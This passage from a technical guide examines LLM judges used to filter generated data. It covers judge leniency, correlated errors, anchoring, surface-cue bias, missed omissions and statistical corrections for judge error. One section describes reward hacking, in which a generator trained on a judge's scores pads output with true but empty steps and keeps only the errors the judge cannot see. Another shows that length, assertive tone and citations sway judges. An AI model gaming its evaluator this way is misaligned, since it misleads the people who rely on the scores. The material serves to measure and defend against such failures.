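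A higher cutoff corrects for a lenient judge that scores everything two points too high. The judges in this study gave only pass/fail verdicts, so the results can't show how much of their leniency a higher cutoff would correct. But more than a quarter of the invalid comments (the paper gives both 26% and 29%) were accepted by all 14 judges, so no way of counting the votes would catch them.

One of the two remedies Jain and colleagues tried was a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. They needed expert labels to choose the threshold of four.

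The other remedy is a regression that uses the keep rate formula to estimate what share of a generator's comments is valid. It looks for the values that best fit all the keep rates while staying close to the expert labels. With labels for five generators, its largest error for the sixth was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The method assumes a judge is equally lenient towards every generator. It also estimates only how many comments are wrong, not which ones, so it can't clean a dataset.

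Judges are still lenient in many 2026 results. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for models that operate computers, wrong accepts outnumbered wrong rejects by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges, and roughly 60–65% of the errors by the best three were wrong accepts. These ratios depend partly on how many wrong items a test contains.

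Other judges are too strict. *OSReward* places GPT-5.2 in a smaller group of judges that catch more failures but reject more successes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges from 2026 gave lower ratings than people did on six of seven datasets with graded criteria. A team therefore has to measure how often its judge accepts wrong records in the team's own data, rather than assuming the judge is lenient or using a figure from another task to correct for leniency.

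### Errors that the judge and the generator share

A judge is least useful for catching mistakes it would have made itself. A generator might write the false triple (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Wei) because it learned in training that he was born in Wei, and a judge that learned the same fact may pass the triple for the same reason. The risk is probably greater when the generator and judge are versions of one model, as in the Chinese histories project.

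*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. This task resembles checking a triple against its source. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

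The overlap can be expressed as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

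Two other studies used a similar measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied labelling of online shopping data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families. Using a judge from a different family therefore reduces the correlation, but most of it remains.

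Better models may not solve the problem either. Kim and others (2025), whose work Kohli cites, compared more than 350 models and found that on some tests models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

A strict filter keeps the records its judge is most confident about, so the judge's most confident errors matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined these errors for Jev, which outputs probabilities and writes no text. The study compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with the verdicts of three LLM judges on the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have led to about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 95% of their verdicts. Some of these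 errors are debatable, because raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated.

### Whether a panel of judges helps

A panel of judges does not always beat its best member. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the weights drew on the correct answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, pooling the verdicts never significantly beat the most accurate judge.

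A majority vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes, so a panel is usually more accurate than its average member. If one member is clearly the best, the others can outvote it when it is right.

A filter can instead require every judge to approve. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of valid records and 30% of wrong ones, and that they reject valid records independently:

| Filter | Valid records kept | Wrong records kept |
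|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 73% | 3% |
| Three judges that all miss the same 20% of wrong records | 73% | 20% |

In the last case, the two extra judges remove 17% of the valid records but leave most of the errors. The second judge in the customer-service study by Chang and colleagues gave a similar result.

A team choosing a second judge should look at which errors it catches on a labelled sample as well as its overall accuracy. Jev is a reason not to assume that a different design means different mistakes. A check that uses other evidence may add more than another model reading the same passage. For example, a program could look up a drug's known properties in a database and send any contradictions to a person.

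### A proposed answer in front of the judge

Because a judge normally sees the record before judging it, it may justify the proposed answer instead of working out its own. This tendency is known as anchoring.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tested LLM judges on the decisions of a program that determines whether entries in two knowledge graphs refer to the same thing. One pair consists of the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the film series, which are different things but share a title and director. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 received each pair with the program's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified that decision.

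The researchers then reversed the decision and left the evidence unchanged. The score moved by more than 2 points for 53–99% of the pairs, depending on the judge, prompt and dataset. This alone doesn't prove anchoring, because a good judge should change its score when a correct decision becomes a wrong one, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge.

The direction of the change is more informative. By this measure, if a judge follows the evidence, its score should move towards the displayed label in no more than about half of the pairs. With a detailed prompt, the share was at or below half in 12 of 15 conditions. With a short prompt, it reached 70–80% for all three judges on one program's decisions about entities with nearly identical names. Anchoring therefore seems most likely when the evidence is inconclusive.

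When the judges saw the decision, the chance that a correct decision outscored a wrong one ranged from 12% to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to predict matches without seeing the decision, they scored matching pairs above non-matching ones 98–100% of the time for one program on the two general datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the task changed along with the prompt, and the randomly chosen non-matching pairs were easy to recognise. The blind method also failed for the other program when the names were nearly identical.

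A generator's explanation can have the same effect as a label. The judges in *OSReward* relied far more on an agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, and they often missed failed attempts when the agent ended by claiming success. In the Chinese histories, the note that Zhang Yi "is Qin's envoy, so he belongs to Qin" is an explanation of this kind.

An extraction team can hide both the explanation and the answer from the judge. It can give the judge the sentence and ask which state Zhang Yi represents, then compare the reply with the record (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Wei). The comparison takes more work when a value can be worded in several ways. This method also can't remove errors that the extractor and judge share, since a judge that associates Zhang Yi with his birthplace may answer "Wei" without having seen the record.

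### Output format

The layout of a record can make its meaning unclear. One medical example is "High dose inhaled salbutamol: tremor, palpitations". A reader has to decide whether this is one relation or two, and whether the dose is part of the drug's name.

In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo extract relations from medical texts, first as free text and then as JSON. Eight judges counted how many relations each output contained and how many were correct. A judge got credit only if both counts matched those of human annotators.

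| Judge | Chemicals and diseases: free text → JSON | Drug interactions: free text → JSON | Drugs and their targets: free text → JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% → 67% | 47% → 54% | 66% → 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% → 70% | 39% → 44% | 42% → 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% → 68% | 25% → 32% | 50% → 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% → 68% | 43% → 44% | 56% → 62% |
| Average of all eight | 39% → 62% | 36% → 41% | 47% → 51% |

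Laskar and colleagues report an average improvement of about 15%, but their detailed results give 10.6 percentage points, most of it from the first dataset. The generator may also have extracted different relations in the two formats, so some of the JSON outputs may have been easier to judge.

These judges had the correct relations, which a filter's judge doesn't have. In a smaller test without the correct relations, GPT-4o's typical counting error on the first dataset was 3.19 for free text and 1.53 for JSON, so the advantage of a fixed structure doesn't seem to depend on having them.

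Even with JSON, the judges got many counts wrong. Training on human verdicts from a neighbouring dataset helped further. After training on verdicts for 500 texts about chemicals and diseases, Qwen's accuracy on drug targets rose from 62% to 76%. All of these models are old, and newer ones may cope better with free text. But converting the output to fixed fields before judging takes almost no extra work, and it lets the judge assess one relation at a time.

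### Length, confident tone and other surface cues

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such biases, mostly by editing pairs of answers in which people preferred one. For example, they made the worse answer longer or more assertive and the better one shorter or less assertive. The table shows how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong after the edit.

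| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Length | Attractive formatting | Assertive tone | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 11% | 22% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 41% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83% | 16% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83% | 38% | 35% | 21% | 6% |

The last two are reward models with the same accuracy on the original answers, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the difference between them. Across all the biases that apply to them, the second switched from the right choice to the wrong one about twice as often as the first (23% against 11%). These percentages somewhat overstate the harm, because the edits also turned some wrong choices into right ones. For Claude, across all 12 biases, 384 choices went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right.

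Judges from 2026 respond to different cues than older judges do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, two from 2024, and eight decision models, which, like Jev, output only probabilities. Its results subtract the verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 LLM judges penalised it, even when it was in the better answer.

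For most of the tests, the decision models reversed 30% of verdicts that they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9, so a strict cutoff would offer some protection. The exceptions were rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding citations to it, which reversed confident verdicts too. The emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, and that marking down the citations may have been reasonable because they were invented. The better-calibrated decision models were no less biased.

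Tone and padding are more likely to sway the judge in free-text fields, supporting passages and explanations than in a triple of two names and a relation, which has little room for either. A team can remove whatever the judge doesn't need, then test what remains by adding an irrelevant sentence to both valid and wrong records and checking whether the scores change. If the team tested only wrong records, a judge that penalises the sentence would look accurate.

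Zhou and colleagues found that training can also reduce these biases while largely preserving accuracy. They trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had the attractive feature, so the feature no longer predicted the right choice.

### Omissions

A record can be accurate in every field and still leave out something important. Suppose a paper states that a compound entered the brain only when the animals also received a second drug. If the generator records that the compound enters the brain and quotes only the part of the sentence that says so, the quotation supports the record. A judge that sees only the record and the quotation cannot detect the omission, so raising the cutoff does not solve the problem.

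A judge given the full source can in principle detect the omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do, using transcripts of medical consultations and notes that summarise them. Each of the 500 pairs of notes had one clean note and one with a single fault. The fault was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

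Eight judge designs read the transcript and scored the notes. They scored the faulty note below the clean one in 79–94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% of the pairs with an omission (chance is 50%). When they judged notes one at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes.

Fox and colleagues tried new wording, voting and automatic prompt improvement. These changed how many notes a judge flagged but did not make it usefully better at flagging the right ones. Changing the cutoff has the same limitation. Fox and colleagues attribute the problem to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to check. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to the models.

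What helped was to turn the missing information into something the judge could look for. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. For the Zhang Yi sentence, the list would include the year, the king, the envoy, the state that sent him, the people he met and the place. The researchers tested two versions:

| Method | Notes with omissions detected | False alarms |
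|---|---|---|
| Separate calls for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call with instructions for both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call cost about a tenth as much per note, but the separate calls show which fact is missing and how serious the omission is. Both methods still miss most omissions, and neither can handle a fact that the note leaves out in one place but includes in another.

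Someone also has to decide which omissions matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same facts, they agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18). In a larger test with a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66. A schema partly solves this for extraction because it lists the fields every record needs, but it doesn't show how many records a page should yield.

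If the judge penalises only false statements, a stricter cutoff also favours a generator that extracts one easy triple from each sentence over one that tries to extract every triple.

### True but empty steps

A judge that checks only correctness gives full marks to a true step that contributes nothing, such as "Niesang is mentioned in the sentence". If the filter averages step scores, such steps can raise a wrong record's average above the cutoff. For example, adding five of them to a record with four correct steps and one that scores 0 raises its average from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting the error. The minimum score stays at 0, so a rule that requires every step to pass still rejects the record.

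A generator may write a few empty steps by accident, but it will write many more if training rewards them. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a passage. When the final answer was right, each sentence of reasoning earned 1 point if a judge found it faithful to the passage and lost 1 point if not. Without a safeguard, this reward encourages the model to write correct sentences that add no information.

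The main safeguard compares each sentence with the earlier ones and counts it as redundant if its similarity to the closest one is above 0.9 and the judge considers it faithful. The penalty is 0.2 times the number of redundant sentences that repeat the same earlier one, so the fifth repetition earns nothing. Another penalty applies when the same word sequences recur too often.

These are the average results of the smallest DeepSeek model on five question sets:

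| Training | Answers faithful to the passage | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated words | 74.1% | 54.7 |

The redundancy penalty made only a small difference, and on two of the five sets one measure was slightly better without it. Preventing literal repetition mattered more. Both penalties apply to repetition, so a generator could still earn points for a new sentence that is true but irrelevant. A judge would have to score usefulness separately to catch such sentences.

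### Training a generator against its judge

Empty steps are an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. A filter only selects from the mistakes the generator already makes. Training on the judge's scores changes those mistakes, because it discourages the ones the judge detects and rewards the rest.

In this invented example, the judge accepts every valid record and every invisible error, and rejects every visible one:

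| Per 100 records | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90 | 91 |
| Visible errors | 8 | 1 |
| Invisible errors | 2 | 8 |
| Keep rate | 92% | 99% |
| Precision of the kept set | 98% | 92% |

The generator has improved slightly. The keep rate makes the improvement look large, but the kept data now contains four times as many errors. Raising the cutoff wouldn't help, because those errors already have top scores.

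Training can also worsen the parts of the output that the judge doesn't score. When Nie and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the answers became more faithful to the passage while the reasoning became less so. Rewarding only the final triples could likewise worsen the translations and entity lists, which matters if an extraction team reuses those steps as training examples.

A second judge not used in training can reveal some cases where the generator is exploiting the training judge's errors. This is probably happening if the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores stall or fall. But judges share many errors, so both sets of scores can rise while the data gets worse. People therefore still need to read a fresh sample of the top-scoring records after each round of training.

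## Measuring and limiting the error that remains

The most direct way to estimate how many errors remain in a filtered dataset is to have people check a random sample of its records against their sources. The judge's verdicts can help with the estimate, but only after people have measured how often the judge is wrong.

### Auditing the kept records

If people check 100 kept records and find 8 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but another 100 records would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95 of every 100 samples.

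The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of checks. It works badly when errors are few. With 2 errors in 100 checks it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and with no errors it has no width at all, as if the audit had proved the dataset perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one performed best on small samples of pass/fail data. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

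(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Records checked | Found wrong | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6–7.0% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1–15.0% |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7–11.1% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5–9.8% |

Quadrupling the number of checks roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. The size of the dataset has little effect, so 400 checks give about as precise an estimate for six million records as for ten thousand.

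A dataset can still contain errors when an audit finds none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n records are all valid is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 100 clean records are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 clean records. Starling's annotators checked 50 records per task, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out an error rate of 6%.

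These formulas assume that each check is independent. If a team saves time by reading every record from 20 papers, one misread methods paragraph can cause errors in ten records, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

### Why the rejected records need a sample too

An audit of kept records measures only precision. A filter with 92% precision may have discarded 1% of the valid records or half of them, and the kept set looks the same in both cases.

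Suppose a filter keeps 7,800 of 10,000 records. People check 200 kept records and find 15 wrong (7.5%), then check 200 rejected ones and find 73 valid (36.5%). Scaling each sample up to its own group gives:

| | Kept (7,800) | Rejected (2,200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 7,215 | 803 | 8,018 |
| Wrong | 585 | 1,397 | 1,982 |

About 80% of the records are valid. The judge accepts 90% of valid records (7,215 of 8,018) and 30% of wrong ones (585 of 1,982). The Wilson interval for the share of valid records in the rejected sample is 30–43%, so the filter discarded between about 660 and 950 valid records.

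The two samples have to be scaled up separately, because pooling them would give the rejected records half the weight when they make up only 22% of the output.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once a team knows how often its judge accepts valid and wrong records, it can estimate the base rate of a new batch without auditing that batch. The keep rate formula from the first section can be rearranged as:

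keep rate = accept rate for wrong items + (accept rate for valid items − accept rate for wrong items) × base rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (keep rate − accept rate for wrong items) / (accept rate for valid items − accept rate for wrong items)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In November 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applied it to LLM judges. Its main example is a judge that accepts 90% of valid items and rejects 70% of wrong ones, like the invented judge used throughout these sections. For that judge, the base rate is (keep rate − 0.3) / 0.6.

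| True share valid | Share the judge passes | Error in the raw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 14 points too high |
| 60% | 66% | 6 points too high |
| 75% | 75% | None |
| 80% | 78% | 2 points too low |
| 95% | 87% | 8 points too low |

When 75% of the records are valid, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. In every hundred records, it passes 30% of the 25 wrong ones and fails 10% of the 75 valid ones, which is 7.5 records in each case. The pass rate overstates the share of valid records when that share is below 75%, because there are more wrong records to pass, and understates it when the share is higher. Comparing two generators by their raw pass rates therefore understates the difference between them. Generators with 60% and 95% valid records differ by 35 points, but their pass rates differ by only 21.

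The two accept rates come from a limited number of human labels, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Let k be the keep rate, b the corrected base rate, v and w the accept rates for valid and wrong items, n the number of records judged, and m_v and m_w the numbers of labelled valid and wrong items. The variance is approximately:

[k(1 − k)/n + b² × v(1 − v)/m_v + (1 − b)² × w(1 − w)/m_w] / (v − w)²

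With 10,000 verdicts, a keep rate of 78%, and 100 labelled items of each type, the estimate is 80% plus or minus 8.5 points. If the team knew the two rates exactly, the margin would be 1.4 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels, so running the judge on more records would barely reduce it.

The paper gives about 200 labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but this assumes a keep rate of 30%. At that rate, this judge's correction implies that no record is valid. At a keep rate of 78%, the formula requires about 560 labels. Splitting the labels unequally, with about two valid items for each wrong one as the paper's rule suggests here, lowers the margin for 200 labels slightly, from 8.5 points to 7.8.

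People could also label 200 random records and ignore the judge, which would give a margin of 5.5 points, narrower than the correction achieves. According to the paper, if a judge is equally accurate on valid and wrong items, the correction can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it does so when between 17% and 83% of items are valid. None of the seven judges tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

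Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a small divisor, v − w, magnifies any mistake in the two rates, and that the rates can differ between generators. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, v − w was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's rates to correct the other's results could reverse the comparison, with an interval that strongly supported the wrong ranking. Fiedler recommends reporting v − w for each generator, with its interval, before trusting a correction.

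Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't divide by v − w. In its simplest form, people label a random sample, and the team takes the pass rate from those labels, adds the judge's pass rate on the full data, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample. If people pass 81% of the sample, the judge passes 79% of it, and the judge passes 78% of the full data, the estimate is 81 + (78 − 79) = 80%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out when methods of this kind have a smaller variance than the older correction. However, the labelled sample must have the same base rate as the full data. The older correction needs only the judge's two accept rates to stay the same, so it suits a team that labelled its sample months earlier, when the generator was worse.

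Like the regression correction for lenient judges, both methods estimate how many records are wrong but not which ones, so they don't clean the dataset. The team also can't apply the correction to the kept set alone, because the judge has already passed every record in it. A second judge could grade that set, but the team would have to measure the second judge's accept rates on kept records, because the errors there are the ones the first judge missed.

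### Testing against a required error level

Sometimes a team needs a decision more than an estimate, for example when a client will accept a generator only if fewer than 10% of its records are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test that uses a judge's verdicts to make this decision. The test assumes that the generator fails the requirement and approves the generator only if there is strong evidence that it meets the requirement.

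The invented judge rejects 10% of valid records and 70% of wrong ones. If exactly 10% of records were wrong, it would reject 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of them. A rejection rate well below 16% is therefore evidence that the generator meets the requirement. To limit the risk of approving a bad generator to about 5%, the test lowers the 16% threshold by:

1.645 × √(0.16 × 0.84/n + 0.1² × w(1 − w)/m_w + 0.9² × v(1 − v)/m_v)

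With 10,000 verdicts and 100 labelled items of each type, the threshold falls to 11.5%. This test is hard to pass because the judge would reject 10% of the records even if all were valid. The table, calculated from the same formulas, shows how good a generator would have to be for an even chance of approval.

| Test, with a requirement of under 10% wrong | True error rate with an even chance of passing |
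|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | 6.5% |
| The invented judge, rates estimated from 200 labels | 2.4% |
| The invented judge, rates known exactly | 9.0% |
| A judge that rejects 2% of valid and 95% of wrong records, rates estimated from 200 labels | 7.7% |

Feng and colleagues call the gap between the second and third rows the "Oracle Gap", and they found it in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. The judge-based test outperformed human labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and prediction-powered methods usually outperformed the test, especially with poor judges. However, the test shows clearly which of the judge's two error rates is causing the trouble. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the test uses the same estimator as the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it has the same weakness when v − w is small.

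According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false approvals in finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may fail with very few labels or very rare errors. They also warn against choosing the judge with the same labels that the test uses, since the best judge's score on those labels is partly due to chance.

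### Choosing which items people label

All of these methods depend on human labels, and experts are expensive. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to get more from each label by choosing the items carefully. Their aim is to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human scores:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. A program calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores across the whole set.
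3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label and repeats the calculation on each.
4. It picks the subset whose result is closest to the result for the whole set.
5. People label only that subset, and the team calculates the correlation between the judge and the people.

The method assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. In tests with five judges on 15 sets of human scores for stories, summaries and medical texts, its average estimation error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error.

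Unell and colleagues report that their method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but those comparisons used errors averaged over 40 trials. In a single trial, which is closer to the situation of a team that labels its data once, the method beat random selection 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest with 5 or 10 labels and had mostly disappeared by 50.

Metric Match estimates correlation, not accuracy. A judge that scores every record two points too high can still correlate perfectly with human scores. The chosen subset is also not a random sample, so the intervals for an audit don't apply to it. Metric Match can help a team choose between judges on a small budget, but the team still needs a random sample to estimate how many of its records are wrong.

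### Accepting only confident verdicts

A team can also limit the errors by using the judge's verdict only when the judge is confident, and sending the other records to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence level so that the accepted verdicts come with a guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence is at or above the chosen level) ≥ 1 − α

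Here α is the rate of disagreement the team will tolerate. The guarantee can fail, with probability at most δ, because the labelled sample used to choose the level might be unrepresentative by chance.

The procedure begins with the strictest confidence level. At each level, it counts the labelled items on which the judge and people disagree and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. The bound is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements with probability δ. If the bound is no more than α, the procedure moves to a lower level. It stops at the first level that fails and uses the one before. In this invented example, α and δ are both 10%:

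| Confidence at least | Labelled items | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | Fail, so use 0.90 |

The observed rate at 0.80 is below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. No level can pass with fewer than 22 labelled items, even if the judge and people agree on all of them.

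Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement. A cheap model judged each pair first, and if its confidence was too low, the pair went to a stronger model. If the confidence of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, was also too low, the system gave no verdict. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
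|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, level chosen from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, level chosen from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing the level from the observed rate met the target about half the time, as expected of a method that ignores chance. Guaranteeing the target left 44% of the pairs without a verdict. In a similar test, people agreed with each other less on the pairs that the system declined to judge (82% against 90%), so some of those pairs had no clear answer.

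The guarantee assumes that the new items and the labelled ones are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by labelling answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the system still met its target in over 90% of splits. Moving from biomedical papers to invoices would be a much larger change, and the earlier results on transferring calibration between domains suggest that it would require new labels.

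Later tests were less encouraging. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the method with newer open models and a target of 85%. It met the target in 91% of splits on one dataset but only 47% on another. They attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. Training a small network to produce better scores raised the figures to 95% and 52%. This explanation may be incomplete, because stopping at the first failed level should in theory protect the guarantee even when the scores are badly ordered, though it would give fewer verdicts. A team should therefore check the guaranteed rate on labelled items that it didn't use to choose the level.

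By default, the guarantee applies to "pass" and "fail" verdicts together, so many correct rejections could hide a high error rate among the passes. A team that cares about the precision of the data it keeps should run the procedure on "pass" verdicts only.

### Regenerating the failed items

Instead of sending a rejected record to a person, a team can have the generator try again. How well this works depends on the judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a correct answer when the generator makes N attempts at a task and the system picks at random among those the judge accepts:

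P(success) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted. Stopping at the first accepted attempt gives the same result. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but the precision for that task stays at a/s.

Across a whole dataset, precision can fall. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the same idea applies to extraction. Suppose the generator's records are valid 95% of the time for half of the sentences and 40% of the time for the other half. With the invented judge, the results are:

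| Attempts allowed | Sentences with a kept record | Precision of the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 86% |
| 2 | 89% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |

Most of the records added by later attempts come from the hard sentences, where a third of what the judge accepts is wrong.

Asking more judges about each attempt doesn't reliably solve this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote lowers precision whenever it raises the accept rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. This happened on those mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

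A retry is more likely to succeed if something about it changes. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, had three small Qwen models write questions and answers about 1,500 passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. They deliberately put faults into about a fifth of the items. Each item then had to pass two checks. One compared its claims with the exact passage the generator had used, and the other scored its general quality without the passage.

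The two checks rejected largely different items. On a separate set of 3,507 labelled dialogue replies, the check against the source had an F1 of 0.61 with the largest judge, compared with 0.18 for the quality score alone. The paper reports that the quality score passed only 14–45% of the faithful replies, depending on the judge, so a filter that doesn't use the source can discard most of the valid data.

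When an item failed the source check, the system varied the generator's randomness setting or gave it stricter instructions to use only the passage. When an item failed the quality check, it showed the generator the judge's criticism and asked for one rewrite. This approach produced 19,940 accepted items across the three generators, 42% more than the 14,047 accepted when the system discarded every failure. With the largest generator, the system accepted 88.5% of items using this approach, compared with 72.2% when it retried the original prompt up to five times.

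Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that their system caught 89.3% of the planted faults with the largest generator, against 48.7% for simple retries. The first figure probably describes the first round of rejections, before any repair, while the second seems to describe the final result. They report that the system rejected 89.3% of the faulty items and 29.3% of the others, which means it would have accepted about 59% of all items. That is close to the 58% that passed the checks before any repair, and far from the final 88.5%. The corresponding figures for simple retries match that method's final acceptance rate. The 89.3% therefore doesn't show that the repaired dataset contains fewer faults.

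The 29.3% also cannot be read as a false-reject rate. Those items had no planted fault, but nobody had confirmed that they were valid, and the generator makes its own mistakes. Only a human check of the rejects could separate the false rejects from the correct ones.

The paper reports no human check of the regenerated records either, although they make up 30% of the accepted data. All of them failed a check at least once before the judge accepted them, and the judge's decision was final. A team that regenerates records should mark them in the dataset and audit them separately, since a low error rate among the records that passed the first time could hide a high one among the regenerated records.

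## Whether filtered data trains better models

Some teams never audit their filtered data. They train a model on it and conclude that the judge works if the model does better on a test. A better score is indirect evidence about the judge, because filtering changes the number of records and the mix of easy and hard cases as well as the error rate.

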